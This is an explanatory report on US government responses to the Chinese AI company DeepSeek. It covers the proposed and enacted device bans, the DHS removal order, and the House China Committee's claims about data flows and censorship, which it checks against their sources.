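# DeepSeek and the US Congress: the device bans and the House China Committee report

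## What is DeepSeek, and how did Washington react to it in 2025?

DeepSeek is an artificial intelligence company in Hangzhou, China. It makes large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and lets anyone download them for free. In January 2025 its chatbot reached the top of Apple's American app store. On February 7 Representatives Josh Gottheimer (a New Jersey Democrat) and Darin LaHood (an Illinois Republican) introduced the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act. In April the House's select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party (the Select Committee, or House China Committee) published "DeepSeek Unmasked", an investigation of the company. Congress then used the defense law of December 2025 to ban DeepSeek at the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove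 DeepSeek's products and other companies' services that use its models, according to *US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems*, a Reuters story carried by KSL.

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, founded the AI company in 2023, after creating a hedge fund, High Flyer. According to the Congressional Research Service's *DeepSeek and the Race to Develop Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a briefing for lawmakers, High Flyer was then reportedly DeepSeek's only funder. Without taking a side, the Service reported that some observers thought the fund's money freed DeepSeek from the pressure of outside investors, while others called the company "state-subsidized" and "state-controlled".

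DeepSeek released R1, the model that caused the stir, on January 20, 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, which means it works through a problem in writing, often going back to fix a mistake, before it answers. DeepSeek built it on V3, a general-purpose model from the previous month. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) rated R1 as comparable to o1, OpenAI's reasoning model at the time.

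By the end of January, DeepSeek had replaced ChatGPT as the top free app in Apple's US store. The company soon stopped registering new users and blamed "large-scale malicious attacks" on its servers. Meanwhile, alarmed investors had sold US stocks. Fortune's *Trump calls DeepSeek a ‘wake-up call’ for U.S. tech* (2025) put the loss at $1 trillion, including about $600 billion at Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI companies use to train their models. Shareholders had been betting that better AI would need ever more of those chips, and a cheap Chinese rival made that bet look worse.

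### The "$6 million" figure

In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek put the model's training cost at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million hours of Nvidia H800 chip time at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Its cluster had 2,048 of these chips, so the main stage of training took less than two months.

The engineers said their figure excluded "prior research and ablation experiments". (An ablation is a test in which engineers remove one component to see how much it mattered.) The figure also excludes wages and the purchase of the chips. Critics of the figure estimated that the chips would have cost tens of millions of dollars, according to the Congressional Research Service.

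The figure also covers V3, not R1, the model that moved the markets. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that 512 H800 chips ran for about 198 hours to train a precursor, R1-Zero, and for about 80 hours to train R1 itself. Preparing data took another 5,000 chip-hours. At the same $2 per chip-hour, the total is a little under $300,000. This is in addition to the cost of V3 and, like the V3 figure, excludes preliminary experiments.

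None of this makes the $5.6 million figure false. As an outside check, *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses standard formulas to estimate that training a model of V3's design would take about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to what DeepSeek reported. V3 was cheap to train for its size largely because it uses a mixture-of-experts design. It has 671 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, but uses only 37 billion of them to process each fragment of text. Microsoft, Google and Meta had reported savings from the same idea in 2022. The reported hours are therefore believable for one successful run. But if the $5.6 million is taken as everything DeepSeek spent, it is a poor basis for the comparison people drew with OpenAI's GPT-4, which cost around $79 million to train by outside estimates. The number and type of chips DeepSeek had became a separate dispute.

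### The app, the open weights and products built on them

"Using DeepSeek" can mean several things, and they differ in who gets to see what the user types.

DeepSeek's hosted service includes its app, its website and the programming interface that developers use to connect their own software. People who use any of these send text to DeepSeek. According to the company's privacy policy, its servers store user data, and most of those servers are in China.

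DeepSeek also published R1's weights, the very large file of numbers that makes up the trained model, under the MIT license, which allows almost any use. It did not release the training data, which is why many researchers prefer the term "open weights" to "open source". Someone who downloads the weights and runs them on their own machine doesn't send their text to anyone. The full R1 needs far more memory than a laptop has, but DeepSeek also released six smaller models, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, and the smallest of these run on ordinary computers. Someone who runs a model on a rented server is trusting the company that owns the server. Within weeks, American companies were hosting R1. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Microsoft and Meta were among those running it on their own machines.

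Other companies also build products on the models, such as coding assistants and search tools. The user's text goes first to the company that sells the product, and DeepSeek receives nothing if that company runs the weights on its own servers. But if the company forwards requests to DeepSeek's programming interface, DeepSeek receives the text, and the user may not know.

The worry about data flowing to China applies to the hosted service and any product that relies on it, but not to a copy of the weights on an American server. Worries about how DeepSeek made the model, or what the model will refuse to discuss, can apply wherever the weights are used. In early 2025, speakers often left unclear which of these worries they meant. Even careful summaries of the Gottheimer–LaHood bill differed on what it would ban. *House lawmakers propose DeepSeek ban on U.S. government devices* (Brown, 2025),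 an Associated Press article, described a ban on an app, whereas the Congressional Research Service described a ban on DeepSeek's models.

### The TikTok precedent

The two sponsors had a template in the December 2022 law that ordered TikTok, the video app of the Chinese company ByteDance, off federal devices. (Brown dates the ban to 2023, when the White House budget office told agencies to carry it out.) TikTok was an easier target for such a law than DeepSeek, because ByteDance had never given the public a version to run on their own machines, so blocking the app blocked the whole product.

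The TikTok ban also shows how such measures usually get through Congress. Normally, a member introduces a bill and the House leadership refers it to a committee, where most bills go no further. The rest must pass the full House and then the Senate in identical words, and the president must sign them, unless two thirds of each chamber vote to override a veto. Sponsors of small bills therefore often attach them to a large one that Congress has to pass anyway. The TikTok ban passed as part of a year-end spending law. Sponsors also often use the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly defense policy law.

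The Select Committee can hold hearings, send letters to companies, publish investigations and recommend policy, but it cannot send a bill to the House floor. Its influence depends on other committees or the executive branch acting on its findings.

### Alarm, and a president who was not alarmed

Gottheimer called DeepSeek "a five alarm national security fire" in the February 6 press release announcing the bill, *Gottheimer, LaHood Introduce New Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Americans from DeepSeek* (Office of Josh Gottheimer, 2025). He and LaHood, the bill's sponsors, both sat on the House Intelligence Committee. They introduced it because a security firm had found code in DeepSeek's login system that could send data to China Mobile, a state-owned telecom company.

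In the same release, LaHood called DeepSeek "a CCP-affiliated company", meaning affiliated with the Chinese Communist Party, which no one had shown. The Hill's *Lawmakers unveil measure banning DeepSeek on government devices* pointed out that DeepSeek has no direct connection to the party in any technical sense, though companies in China must hand over data if the government asks for it. Gottheimer softened his own claim a little over time. In February he cited "deeply disturbing evidence" that China was using DeepSeek to steal Americans' data. In a March letter, which the Office of Darin LaHood published, he and LaHood wrote that the same "deeply disturbing evidence" showed that the party "could use" DeepSeek in this way. He could defend only the March wording, because he had told Confino (2025), in *Congressman sponsoring DeepSeek ban says China has ‘tried many, many’ times*, that he was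 asking for a classified briefing to find out what the app had collected. He presented the ban as a first step while Congress investigated.

On February 7, the day the bill was introduced, a reporter in the Oval Office asked President Trump whether DeepSeek was a national security threat. Trump said no, and added that if the reports were right, AI would be much less expensive than people had thought: "I view that as a very good development, not a bad development" (American Presidency Project, *Remarks Prior to a Meeting With Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba of Japan*, 2025). He had told House Republicans much the same on January 27, while also warning that DeepSeek should be a "wake-up call" for American industry. The Internet Governance Project (2025), a research group skeptical of treating the model as a security threat, praised the February answer as forthright and pragmatic. After saying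 no, however, Trump talked only about price. He did not say whether federal employees should use a Chinese company's chatbot, so he and the bill's sponsors disagreed less than the headlines suggested.

Most other leaders talked about the race with China and hardly mentioned devices. *DeepSeek’s Rise Creates Urgency and Uncertainty for President Trump’s AI Agenda* (2025), a round-up by the law firm Mintz, reports that Chuck Schumer, the Senate's top Democrat, said China was catching up, and that House Speaker Mike Johnson accused it of stealing American intellectual property. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said R1 proved that Trump had been right to repeal President Biden's AI rules, since China had not burdened its own companies in the same way, but Fortune (2025) noted that China had recently adopted extensive rules of its own. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, went furthest,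 with a bill to stop all trade in AI technology between the two countries.

### Had export controls failed?

The sharpest policy argument was about chips. In late 2022 the Commerce Department barred Nvidia from selling the H100, then the company's leading AI chip, to China. Nvidia responded with the slower H800, which it could legally sell there until the department banned that chip too in October 2023. DeepSeek says it trained V3 and R1 on H800s.

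Yasir Atalan, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, wrote in *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race* that R1 had arrived "contrary to what export controls promised". Sebastian Elbaum, a computer scientist writing in the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek*, thought the controls might even have helped, because engineers without the best hardware had to find clever ways to economize. John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the Select Committee, instead called for the controls to be strengthened quickly, and some leading American AI companies agreed with him. The House Foreign Affairs Committee worried that H100 chips were reaching China through third countries, according to *Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek Triggers a Wide U.S. Policy Response*, a survey by the law firm Wiley.

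If DeepSeek's account of its hardware is true, R1 is good evidence that the 2022 rule had a loophole, and Moolenaar's side can fairly say that Commerce closed it late. R1 is much weaker evidence that controls cannot work, because nobody knows what the same engineers would have built with unlimited H100s. Elbaum's point does not settle the matter either. Scarcity may well have made DeepSeek more efficient, but the company would still be better off with more chips.

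Julia Stoyanovich, director of New York University's Center for Responsible AI, told a House science subcommittee that a "Cold War" over AI benefited nobody because people find ways to do things "differently, cheaper, and better", according to NYU Tandon's *US House Select Committee report accuses DeepSeek of spying*. In her written testimony, she recommended support for open research and strong data protection rules. Unlike a ban on one company's app, such rules could cover any app that collects Americans' data.

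### The first bans, and how much use there was to stop

Federal agencies acted against DeepSeek before any law required it. In late January, the Navy told its personnel to avoid DeepSeek. The Department of Agriculture blocked the service on January 28 and the Transportation Department on January 30, and NASA and the Pentagon also acted that month. The House's chief administrative officer restricted it for congressional staff. By mid-March, Commerce Department bureaus had emailed their employees not to download DeepSeek's apps or view its websites, according to Reuters' *US Commerce department bureaus ban China's DeepSeek on government devices, sources say*.

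States moved almost as fast. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas banned DeepSeek from state devices on January 31, together with RedNote, a Chinese alternative to TikTok. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York followed on February 10, and Virginia did on February 11. On March 3, Gottheimer and LaHood wrote to governors urging the remaining states to do the same. By March 21, The Conference Board's *State and Federal Governments Move to Ban DeepSeek on Government Devices* (2025) also listed Tennessee among the states with bans. A coalition of 21 state attorneys general, in turn, asked Congress to pass a law.

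Very few federal employees appear to have tried to use DeepSeek. FedScoop's *Federal workers rarely seek DeepSeek, but it's happened*, from June 2025, found one attempt at the Department of Agriculture since January, which the department's filter blocked. White House staff had asked agencies about DeepSeek when it first came out, and a former official said nothing significant came of it. Another former official said the Treasury's existing purchasing rules would have kept DeepSeek out without anyone naming it.

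These findings have gaps. The Agriculture Department would not say whether anyone had tried DeepSeek before it was blocked, and several departments did not reply. The Pentagon imposed its block after finding that some employees had already used the service. Some staff also had legitimate reasons to use DeepSeek. In March the Energy Department barred it from department equipment and from personal devices that connect to its networks, but allowed conditional exceptions for AI research at the national laboratories. A former official told FedScoop that a formal ban would add little to the blocks already in place. The former official argued that Congress would do more good by getting federal staff better AI tools, so they had no reason to use "worse Chinese models in the first place".

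## What would the device-ban bill do, and which bans became binding?

Each agency that blocked DeepSeek in early 2025 made its own decision and could have reversed it at any time. H.R. 1121, the *No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), would set one rule for the whole executive branch, but Congress has not passed it. The bans that now bind federal agencies come from two sections of the December 2025 defense law and from an order that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) issued in July 2026. These bans differ in scope from the bill and from each other.

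### H.R. 1121, clause by clause

The bill is very short and follows the 2022 TikTok law almost word for word, with the names changed. Its key term, "covered application", means the DeepSeek application or any successor application or service from High Flyer or a company High Flyer owns. The text does not mention models, weights or artificial intelligence, so the Associated Press, which described a ban on an app, was closer to the wording than the Congressional Research Service.

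The borrowed wording fits DeepSeek badly. ByteDance owned TikTok, so a clause about ByteDance and its companies covered any replacement for the app. High Flyer is linked to DeepSeek through Liang Wenfeng, who controls the partnership that, on paper, owns 99% of DeepSeek. If DeepSeek retired its chatbot and launched another under a new name, a lawyer could argue that neither High Flyer nor any company it owns had made the new chatbot.

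The bill would bind every "executive agency", a procurement-law term that covers cabinet departments, military departments, independent agencies and wholly government-owned corporations. It would not cover Congress or the courts. It would reach some contractors' equipment, because it adopts the standard legal definition of "information technology", which includes equipment that a contract requires the contractor to use but not equipment the contractor acquires incidentally.

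The bill would give the director of the Office of Management and Budget 60 days to write "standards and guidelines" that require agencies to remove the app, but it would not order the removal directly. The director would first have to consult the General Services Administration, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the Director of National Intelligence and the Secretary of Defense. Agencies would have no statutory deadline for removing the app. The heading refers to a "prohibition on the use of DeepSeek", but the operative sentence requires only removal and contains no rule about buying.

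The standards would have to include exceptions for law enforcement, national security work and security researchers. An agency that used an exception would have to draw up and document steps to reduce the risk. The research exception is narrower than the one the Energy Department had given its laboratories, because it would not cover other researchers, such as a chemist who wants to compare DeepSeek with other models.

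Twelve Democrats and six Republicans signed on to the bill on the first day. They included Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, then the Select Committee's top Democrat. The House sent the bill to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, where it remained according to congressional records from 2026. Senators Jacky Rosen (a Nevada Democrat), Jon Husted (an Ohio Republican) and Pete Ricketts (a Nebraska Republican) introduced a Senate companion later in February 2025. Neither bill has become law.

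### Two broader bills

Josh Hawley's bill, which was introduced in January 2025 but did not pass, would have banned imports of Chinese AI technology and exports of American AI technology to China, along with joint research and investment. Unlike the device bans, it would have applied to everyone in the United States, with criminal penalties. If downloading a file counts as importing it, a student who downloaded R1's weights for a class project would have broken the law.

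The No Adversarial AI Act, introduced in June 2025, would also apply only to federal agencies, but it covers AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea rather than just one company. Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi introduced it in the House, and Rick Scott (a Florida Republican) and Gary Peters (a Michigan Democrat) in the Senate. Moolenaar opened a hearing on the subject by saying that "we are in a new Cold War". Under the bill, the Federal Acquisition Security Council, a group of officials from several agencies who assess risks in what the government buys, would keep a public list of the covered systems. According to SecurityWeek's *Bipartisan Bill Aims to Block Chinese AI From Federal Agencies*, the bill has exceptions for research and counterterrorism.

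A list has an advantage over a bill that names DeepSeek, because several Chinese companies give away capable models, and an official who may not use DeepSeek's can download a competitor's instead. But a rule based on a developer's country also covers models that nobody has examined and found dangerous. Congress has not settled that argument. In October 2026, Moolenaar was still describing what his bill would do "if passed".

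### What Congress enacted in December 2025

President Trump signed the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2026 on December 18, 2025. Two of its sections mention DeepSeek. They apply to different parts of the government and are worded differently.

Section 1532 covers the Defense Department. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, a copy of the text in an online collection of AI laws, differs considerably from H.R. 1121. The section bans "covered artificial intelligence", which includes any AI, or successor AI, that DeepSeek developed, whether it reaches the user as an app, a website or a file of weights. Because the section names DeepSeek as a developer, the ban would also apply to a new DeepSeek chatbot under another name. It also covers AI from High Flyer, from any entity that High Flyer owns, funds or supports, and from any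 entity in which High Flyer directly or indirectly holds at least 20%.

The Secretary of Defense had 30 days, until January 17, 2026, to require the department to exclude and remove this AI from its systems and devices. From the same date, no contractor may use it "with respect to the performance of a contract" with the department, so contractors can still use DeepSeek in work for other customers. The Secretary can waive the ban case by case for scientific research, national security testing and evaluation, counterterrorism and other operations, or "mission critical functions". The Secretary must then take the steps he or she considers necessary to limit the risk.

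The section is much less strict toward other Chinese AI companies than toward DeepSeek, a point several summaries get wrong. It defines a "covered artificial intelligence company" very broadly, as one that is based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, is under the uncontrolled influence of one of those countries, or appears on certain US government lists, including the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. But the Secretary only has to "consider issuing" guidance against those companies whose AI the Secretary finds to be a national security risk, and could comply with the law without issuing any. If the Secretary does issue guidance, the ban on contractors follows automatically.

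The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) nevertheless says that the section prohibits the department from using systems from the four countries. AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions* makes the same mistake, and even the AGORA editors' short summary above the text conflates the two categories. The error matters to Pentagon contractors. A contractor that uses Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, would be breaking the law on the Research Service's reading. But the actual wording of section 1532 doesn't forbid this unless the Secretary has issued guidance against Alibaba's AI.

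Section 6604 covers the intelligence agencies and again targets an app. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604* defines the "covered application" as the DeepSeek application or any successor application or service. The drafters dropped the High Flyer clause, which removed the ownership problem in H.R. 1121. The Director of National Intelligence had 60 days, until February 16, 2026, to write initial standards for removing the app from "national security systems", which are mainly those that handle classified information or serve intelligence and military operations. The standards cover systems that contractors run for an intelligence agency, and they must allow exceptions for national security and research.

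Section 6604 therefore covers more machines than just an agency's own devices, but it covers less of DeepSeek than section 1532 does. Neither section includes an explanation for the difference. The most likely reason is that the NDAA's intelligence provisions come from a separate bill, written by different people who started from H.R. 1121's wording.

### The Homeland Security order

Neither section covered the civilian agencies, which were the main target of H.R. 1121. DHS dealt with those agencies under an existing law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which created the Federal Acquisition Security Council. On the council's recommendation, the Secretary of Homeland Security can order civilian agencies to stop buying a product and remove it. The company concerned can respond before the order is issued and challenge it in a federal appeals court afterwards.

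Secretary Markwayne Mullin issued Exclusion and Removal Order 2026-01 on this basis. The fullest press account, *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), comes from Bot Mutiny, a small news site, and quotes the order at length. The order's release date is July 24, 2026, but the public learned of it only on October 19, a day before the notice appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.

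Agencies must exclude DeepSeek and its affiliates from procurement, including from lists of approved products and online marketplaces. They must also immediately remove the companies' products from their systems, along with "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", or seek an exception. Reuters, in a story carried by KSL, reported that the purchasing ban also covers third-party services. That reading makes sense, since an agency would gain nothing by buying a product it had to remove at once.

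The phrase about third-party products is by far the broadest in any of these texts, and its limits are unclear. It plainly covers a coding assistant that runs on DeepSeek's weights. Read literally, it could also cover accounting software whose programmers asked DeepSeek for help with the code, because they "developed" the product "using" DeepSeek. DHS is very unlikely to have meant that, since nobody could enforce it. It is harder to say whether the phrase covers a model that an American company trained on R1's answers but that contains none of DeepSeek's weights.

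DHS's reasons are narrower than the ban. Most concern the hosted service: DeepSeek's servers are in China, Chinese law gives the state wide access to private companies' infrastructure, creating an account exposes personal information, and the Chinese government could obtain what federal employees type. DHS also cited research that found critical vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's iPhone app. Only one sentence from DHS applies to a copy of the weights on an American server, a warning that the models themselves "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". This describes a possibility, not a finding, though a cautious buyer might still consider it sufficient reason.

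The DHS order's footnotes cite DeepSeek's privacy policy, an analysis of the iPhone app by the security firm NowSecure, and a House select committee report that is almost certainly "DeepSeek Unmasked". The citation does not show that the report changed anyone's mind, and the Federal Acquisition Security Council had made its own recommendation.

An agency that wants an exception must apply in writing within 60 days of the order's issuance and give a "compelling justification", such as harm to a critical function, and CISA decides whether to grant it. Bot Mutiny pointed out that the notice does not specify when the 60 days start. The deadline was September 22 if they started on July 24, four weeks before the public knew of the order, and is December 19 if they started with publication on October 20. The word "issuance" suggests the July date, and agencies had presumably received the order by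 then. In that case, a vendor that first read about the order in October was too late to ask its customer to apply.

The order does not apply to national security systems or to systems that hold the most tightly restricted intelligence. The 2018 Act leaves those systems to the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence, who can issue their own orders. The DeepSeek order also does not bind private businesses or individuals (The Korea Times, *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies*, 2026).

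Moolenaar welcomed the order in the Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). He called DeepSeek "a dangerous AI model that has no place in the federal government" and presented his own bill as the next step. Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning accused Washington of "overstretching" the concept of national security and promised to protect Chinese companies' rights. ABC News' *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that DeepSeek did not immediately comment. The notice came out less than a month before Trump's planned meeting with President Xi Jinping.

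With the order in force, passing H.R. 1121 would do little except make a ban harder to reverse, since a future secretary could withdraw the order but only Congress could repeal a statute. But the bill as drafted covers only the app.

### A contractor with downloaded weights

Suppose a company has a federal contract to summarize letters from the public. It downloads R1's weights and runs them on its own server in Virginia, so no text reaches DeepSeek. Whether this is legal depends on which agency hired the company.

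| Text | Status | Whom it binds | Does it forbid this use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 1121 | Not law | Executive agencies | Probably not, since it covers the app |
| No Adversarial AI Act | Not law | Federal agencies | Probably, if the council lists DeepSeek |
| Hawley's bill | Not law | Everyone in the United States | Yes, if a download is an import |
| NDAA section 1532 | Law | Defense Department and its contractors | Yes, on a Pentagon contract |
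| NDAA section 6604 | Law | Intelligence agencies, for national security systems | Doubtful, since it covers the app |
| Order 2026-01 | In force | Civilian agencies | Almost certainly, on a civilian contract |

The Pentagon case is the simplest. DeepSeek developed R1, and the contractor is using it to perform the contract, which is lawful only with a waiver.

If the customer is the Department of Agriculture, the contractor could make only a weak argument that the order doesn't apply because it requires removal from *agency* systems and the server belongs to the contractor. The agency is buying a service that runs on DeepSeek's model, which the order forbids on Reuters' reading, and federal information security law already makes agencies responsible for systems that contractors run on their behalf. A standard procurement clause in use since December 2023 also forbids contractors to supply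 or use a product in performing a contract if an order of this kind bans it.

The bans may leave a gap at some intelligence agencies. Section 1532 covers the many that belong to the Defense Department, such as the National Security Agency, but not the Central Intelligence Agency. If a contractor ran DeepSeek's weights on a classified CIA system, neither section 1532 nor the DHS order would apply. Section 6604 might, but its term "DeepSeek application" does not clearly describe model weights running inside someone else's program. The Director of National Intelligence could close the gap by writing broad standards or issuing an order under the 2018 Act.

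### How an agency could find out

Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, called third-party implementations a major tracking challenge. The order's interim measures would not help much with them. DHS encouraged agencies to monitor traffic in and out of their networks, log more of it and flag unusual activity until they had removed DeepSeek completely. This monitoring can catch an employee who uses the hosted service, but not the contractor in Virginia. Downloading the full R1, which takes up hundreds of gigabytes, would have been conspicuous, but the download crossed the contractor's network and not the agency's, perhaps long before the order existed.

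An inspector with access to the server could identify the model more reliably. Everyone who downloads R1 gets the same files, so a checksum, a short code calculated from a file's contents, will identify an unaltered copy under any name. Further training changes the weights, so the checksum no longer matches. The inspector can then compare the model's structure and vocabulary with the original's, or measure how similar the two sets of weights are. Asking the chatbot who made it is a poor test, because models often name the wrong company and a developer can train one to give any answer.

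Most agencies have no access to the server. They buy a finished product and see only its output, so in practice they have to rely on a written declaration in which the vendor lists every model behind the product, including those its suppliers use, with a penalty for false answers. That would deter a contractor who knows which models the product uses. It would be less effective with a vendor that rents its AI from a second company, because that company can switch to a cheaper model without telling anyone.

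## Does DeepSeek send Americans' data to China, and does it censor answers?

DeepSeek says it stores its users' data in China, and it censors answers about Chinese politics. Nobody has publicly shown that it gives Americans' data to the Chinese Communist Party, although both Republicans and Democrats said it does when they announced "DeepSeek Unmasked".

The House Select Committee on the CCP, under Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi, published its report on DeepSeek on April 16, 2025. The committee found that the app sends Americans' data to China through infrastructure connected to China Mobile, and that DeepSeek covertly changes answers to match party propaganda. It also thought it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had copied American models, and said the company appeared to use Nvidia chips that US rules keep from China.

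The committee made two recommendations. The first has ten parts, eight of them about export controls. In the ninth, the committee asks for standards to protect American models from copying and theft, and in the tenth, for a ban on federal purchase and use of Chinese models. The second recommendation is that the government track China's progress toward very advanced AI and plan for its military use. Neither recommendation covers private Americans who enter personal information into DeepSeek, although the committee's first finding is about them.

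### What the committee found out for itself

On data and censorship, the House China Committee relied on published material: news articles, security firms' tests, DeepSeek's privacy policy and Chinese laws. Its report also mentions side-by-side tests of DeepSeek, ChatGPT and Claude, without giving the number of questions. Only three of the report's 43 endnotes cite documents the committee had gathered. Two cite Chinese corporate filings, which support the account of who owns DeepSeek, and the third cites a letter from OpenAI about copying. Committee members or staff also met leaders of American AI companies.

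The House China Committee collected other people's findings, but in several places it claimed more than those sources had found. The claims in the press releases were stronger still.

The Republican majority's press release, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), lists six findings from the report. The Democratic minority's release, *Krishnamoorthi, Moolenaar Release Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), lists four, leaving out censorship and Nvidia's "corporate complicity". Both releases say that DeepSeek sends user data "to the Chinese Communist Party", but the heading in the report says "to China". The report says it is "highly likely" that DeepSeek was trained on material unlawfully obtained from American models. The Democrats wrote that it "was likely trained" on such material, while the Republicans wrote that it "was trained" on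 it.

### Where the data goes

DeepSeek collects users' chat history, details of their devices and the way they type. It states in its privacy policy that it stores user data in China, so this part of the committee's claim is not in dispute.

Once the data is in China, Chinese law applies to it. The committee cited four statutes that it said "compel companies to share data with state authorities". The most important is the National Intelligence Law of 2017, which requires organizations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. The Data Security Law of 2021 requires companies to cooperate when the police or state security agencies need data for an investigation. The committee also listed the Personal Information Protection Law, though that law mainly limits what companies may do with personal data.

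American companies also have to hand over data when a court orders it, but a Chinese company has little chance of resisting a government demand because China's courts answer to the same party as its security services. China's Foreign Ministry said in February 2025 that Beijing had never required companies or individuals to collect or store data illegally. The concern, however, is about demands that Chinese law allows.

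### The China Mobile code

The committee's evidence of a closer tie to the state came from Feroot, a Canadian security company. Feroot examined DeepSeek's web login page and found a script that was deliberately made very hard to read. The deciphered script contained links to China Mobile systems that verify users' identities. It also appeared to collect detailed information about the user's device, a technique called fingerprinting, which many companies use for security and advertising.

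The Associated Press asked two academics, Joel Reardon in Calgary and Serge Egelman at Berkeley, to check the code. Tau (2025) reports in *Researchers link DeepSeek’s chatbot to Chinese Mobile* that both confirmed the links. But neither they nor Feroot saw any data go to China Mobile when they tested logins in North America. Reardon thought the code probably became active for some users or some ways of logging in. A login option for people with Chinese phone numbers would fit, though nobody has confirmed this. The researchers did not examine the mobile app, and neither DeepSeek nor China Mobile answered the Associated Press's questions.

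Feroot wrote that the code "suggests" China Mobile "may" have a part in creating accounts and logging in. Its chief executive, Ivan Tsarynny, was less cautious, telling the Associated Press that it was hard to believe "something like this was accidental".

The committee conceded that "the extent of data transmission remains unconfirmed", but wrote in the next paragraph that DeepSeek "ensures" that Americans' data is stored on and passes through networks the Chinese government controls. The Feroot finding cannot support that claim, because the only people who looked for such a transfer from North America did not find one.

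### The iPhone app

NowSecure, an American company that sells security tests of mobile apps, ran DeepSeek's iPhone app on real devices and watched its traffic. NowSecure (2025) found that the app switched off an Apple protection that normally stops apps from sending unencrypted data. The app sent some registration and device data without encryption, including the phone's language setting and operating system details. Anyone watching the network could read this data, and an attacker with enough access could change it. NowSecure pointed out that Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that had broken into American internet providers, could have done both without DeepSeek's help.

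The app also encrypted some stored data with an outdated method and a key written into the app, so anyone who examined the app's code could recover the key. It sent tracking data, including the device's name, to Volcengine, a cloud service owned by ByteDance. The device's name can identify a person because many iPhones carry their owner's name.

These are real faults, but the committee exaggerated them when it wrote that DeepSeek sends "much of its data without meaningful security measures". The committee's source was a news article on the mobile app. NowSecure's detailed results describe unencrypted registration and device data but no unencrypted conversations, and they list the address that handles chats as using ordinary web encryption. One Volcengine address that NowSecure checked was in the United States, on a network registered to an American company. NowSecure warned that ByteDance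 might still access the data from China, which is possible, but the test could not show this.

According to Pixel Envy's *Experts Flag Security, Privacy Risks in DeepSeek A.I. App for iOS*, NowSecure's most pressing concerns had little to do with the app's country of origin. A careless American developer could have made the same mistakes. DeepSeek could fix them with an update, but its servers would still be in China and subject to Chinese law.

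Public evidence shows that DeepSeek stores data in China, where the state can legally demand it, but not that the state or the party has received any American's data. If Chinese officials did ask for it, outsiders would probably never know, because the request and the copying would both happen inside China. An agency that handles sensitive information therefore has good reason to block the service without waiting for proof. The Homeland Security order rests mainly on this kind of risk.

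Running DeepSeek's open weights offline sends no data to China, because no text leaves the computer. NowSecure suggested running the model privately or using a copy hosted by a company such as Microsoft, but added that the censorship built into the model would remain.

### Where the 85% figure came from

The committee wrote that DeepSeek "alters or suppresses" answers on politically sensitive topics in 85% of cases. Its source was a January 2025 blog post by Ian Webster, a co-founder of Promptfoo, which makes software for testing AI models.

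For *1,156 Questions Censored by DeepSeek*, Webster wrote some questions on subjects the Chinese Communist Party was likely to censor, then used AI to generate more. He sent the resulting 1,360 prompts, about 20 per topic, to R1 through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to models on various companies' servers. He did not use DeepSeek's app. R1 skipped its usual written reasoning when it gave a stock political reply, so Webster counted all 1,156 replies without reasoning, 85% of the total, as censored.

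The Republican press release changed this to "More than 85% of DeepSeek's responses". Suppose someone asks DeepSeek 1,000 questions, 20 of them on topics like Webster's. If DeepSeek censored 85% of those, it would censor 17 answers, or 1.7% of the total. The share for ordinary users is unknown, but most people ask chatbots about homework, code and recipes far more often than about Taiwanese independence. Taipei Times (2025) also reported that DeepSeek altered or suppressed "up to 85 percent of responses", while Tech Policy Press kept the restriction to sensitive topics.

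Even for sensitive topics, the figure is flawed because many of Webster's prompts asked for help with something illegal or dangerous, such as getting around media restrictions in Taipei to broadcast political messages. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) gave the 1,156 censored prompts to OpenAI's o3-mini-high, which refused about 83% of them. That leaves roughly 200 prompts, or 14% of the original 1,360, that R1 blocked and the American model did not. The two models may still have behaved differently on the rest, since a refusal gives the user no false information, whereas R1 often replied with a nationalist speech.

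R1 was also inconsistent in what it refused. Ars Technica reporters got detailed answers to some prompts that Promptfoo had recorded as refused, according to *The questions the Chinese government doesn’t want DeepSeek AI to answer*, Kowatek's repost of their article.

Webster and the committee disagreed about why DeepSeek censors answers. The committee called the censorship "a calculated effort to expand the PRC's control over global information". Webster found it crude and easy to get around, and guessed that DeepSeek had done the minimum needed to satisfy the authorities. Chinese rules from 2023 require AI services to reflect "core socialist values", but they apply to services offered to the public in China. DeepSeek may not have bothered to make a different model for everyone else. The test results fit either explanation, and American users get the same censored answers in both cases.

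### Censorship in the app and in the weights

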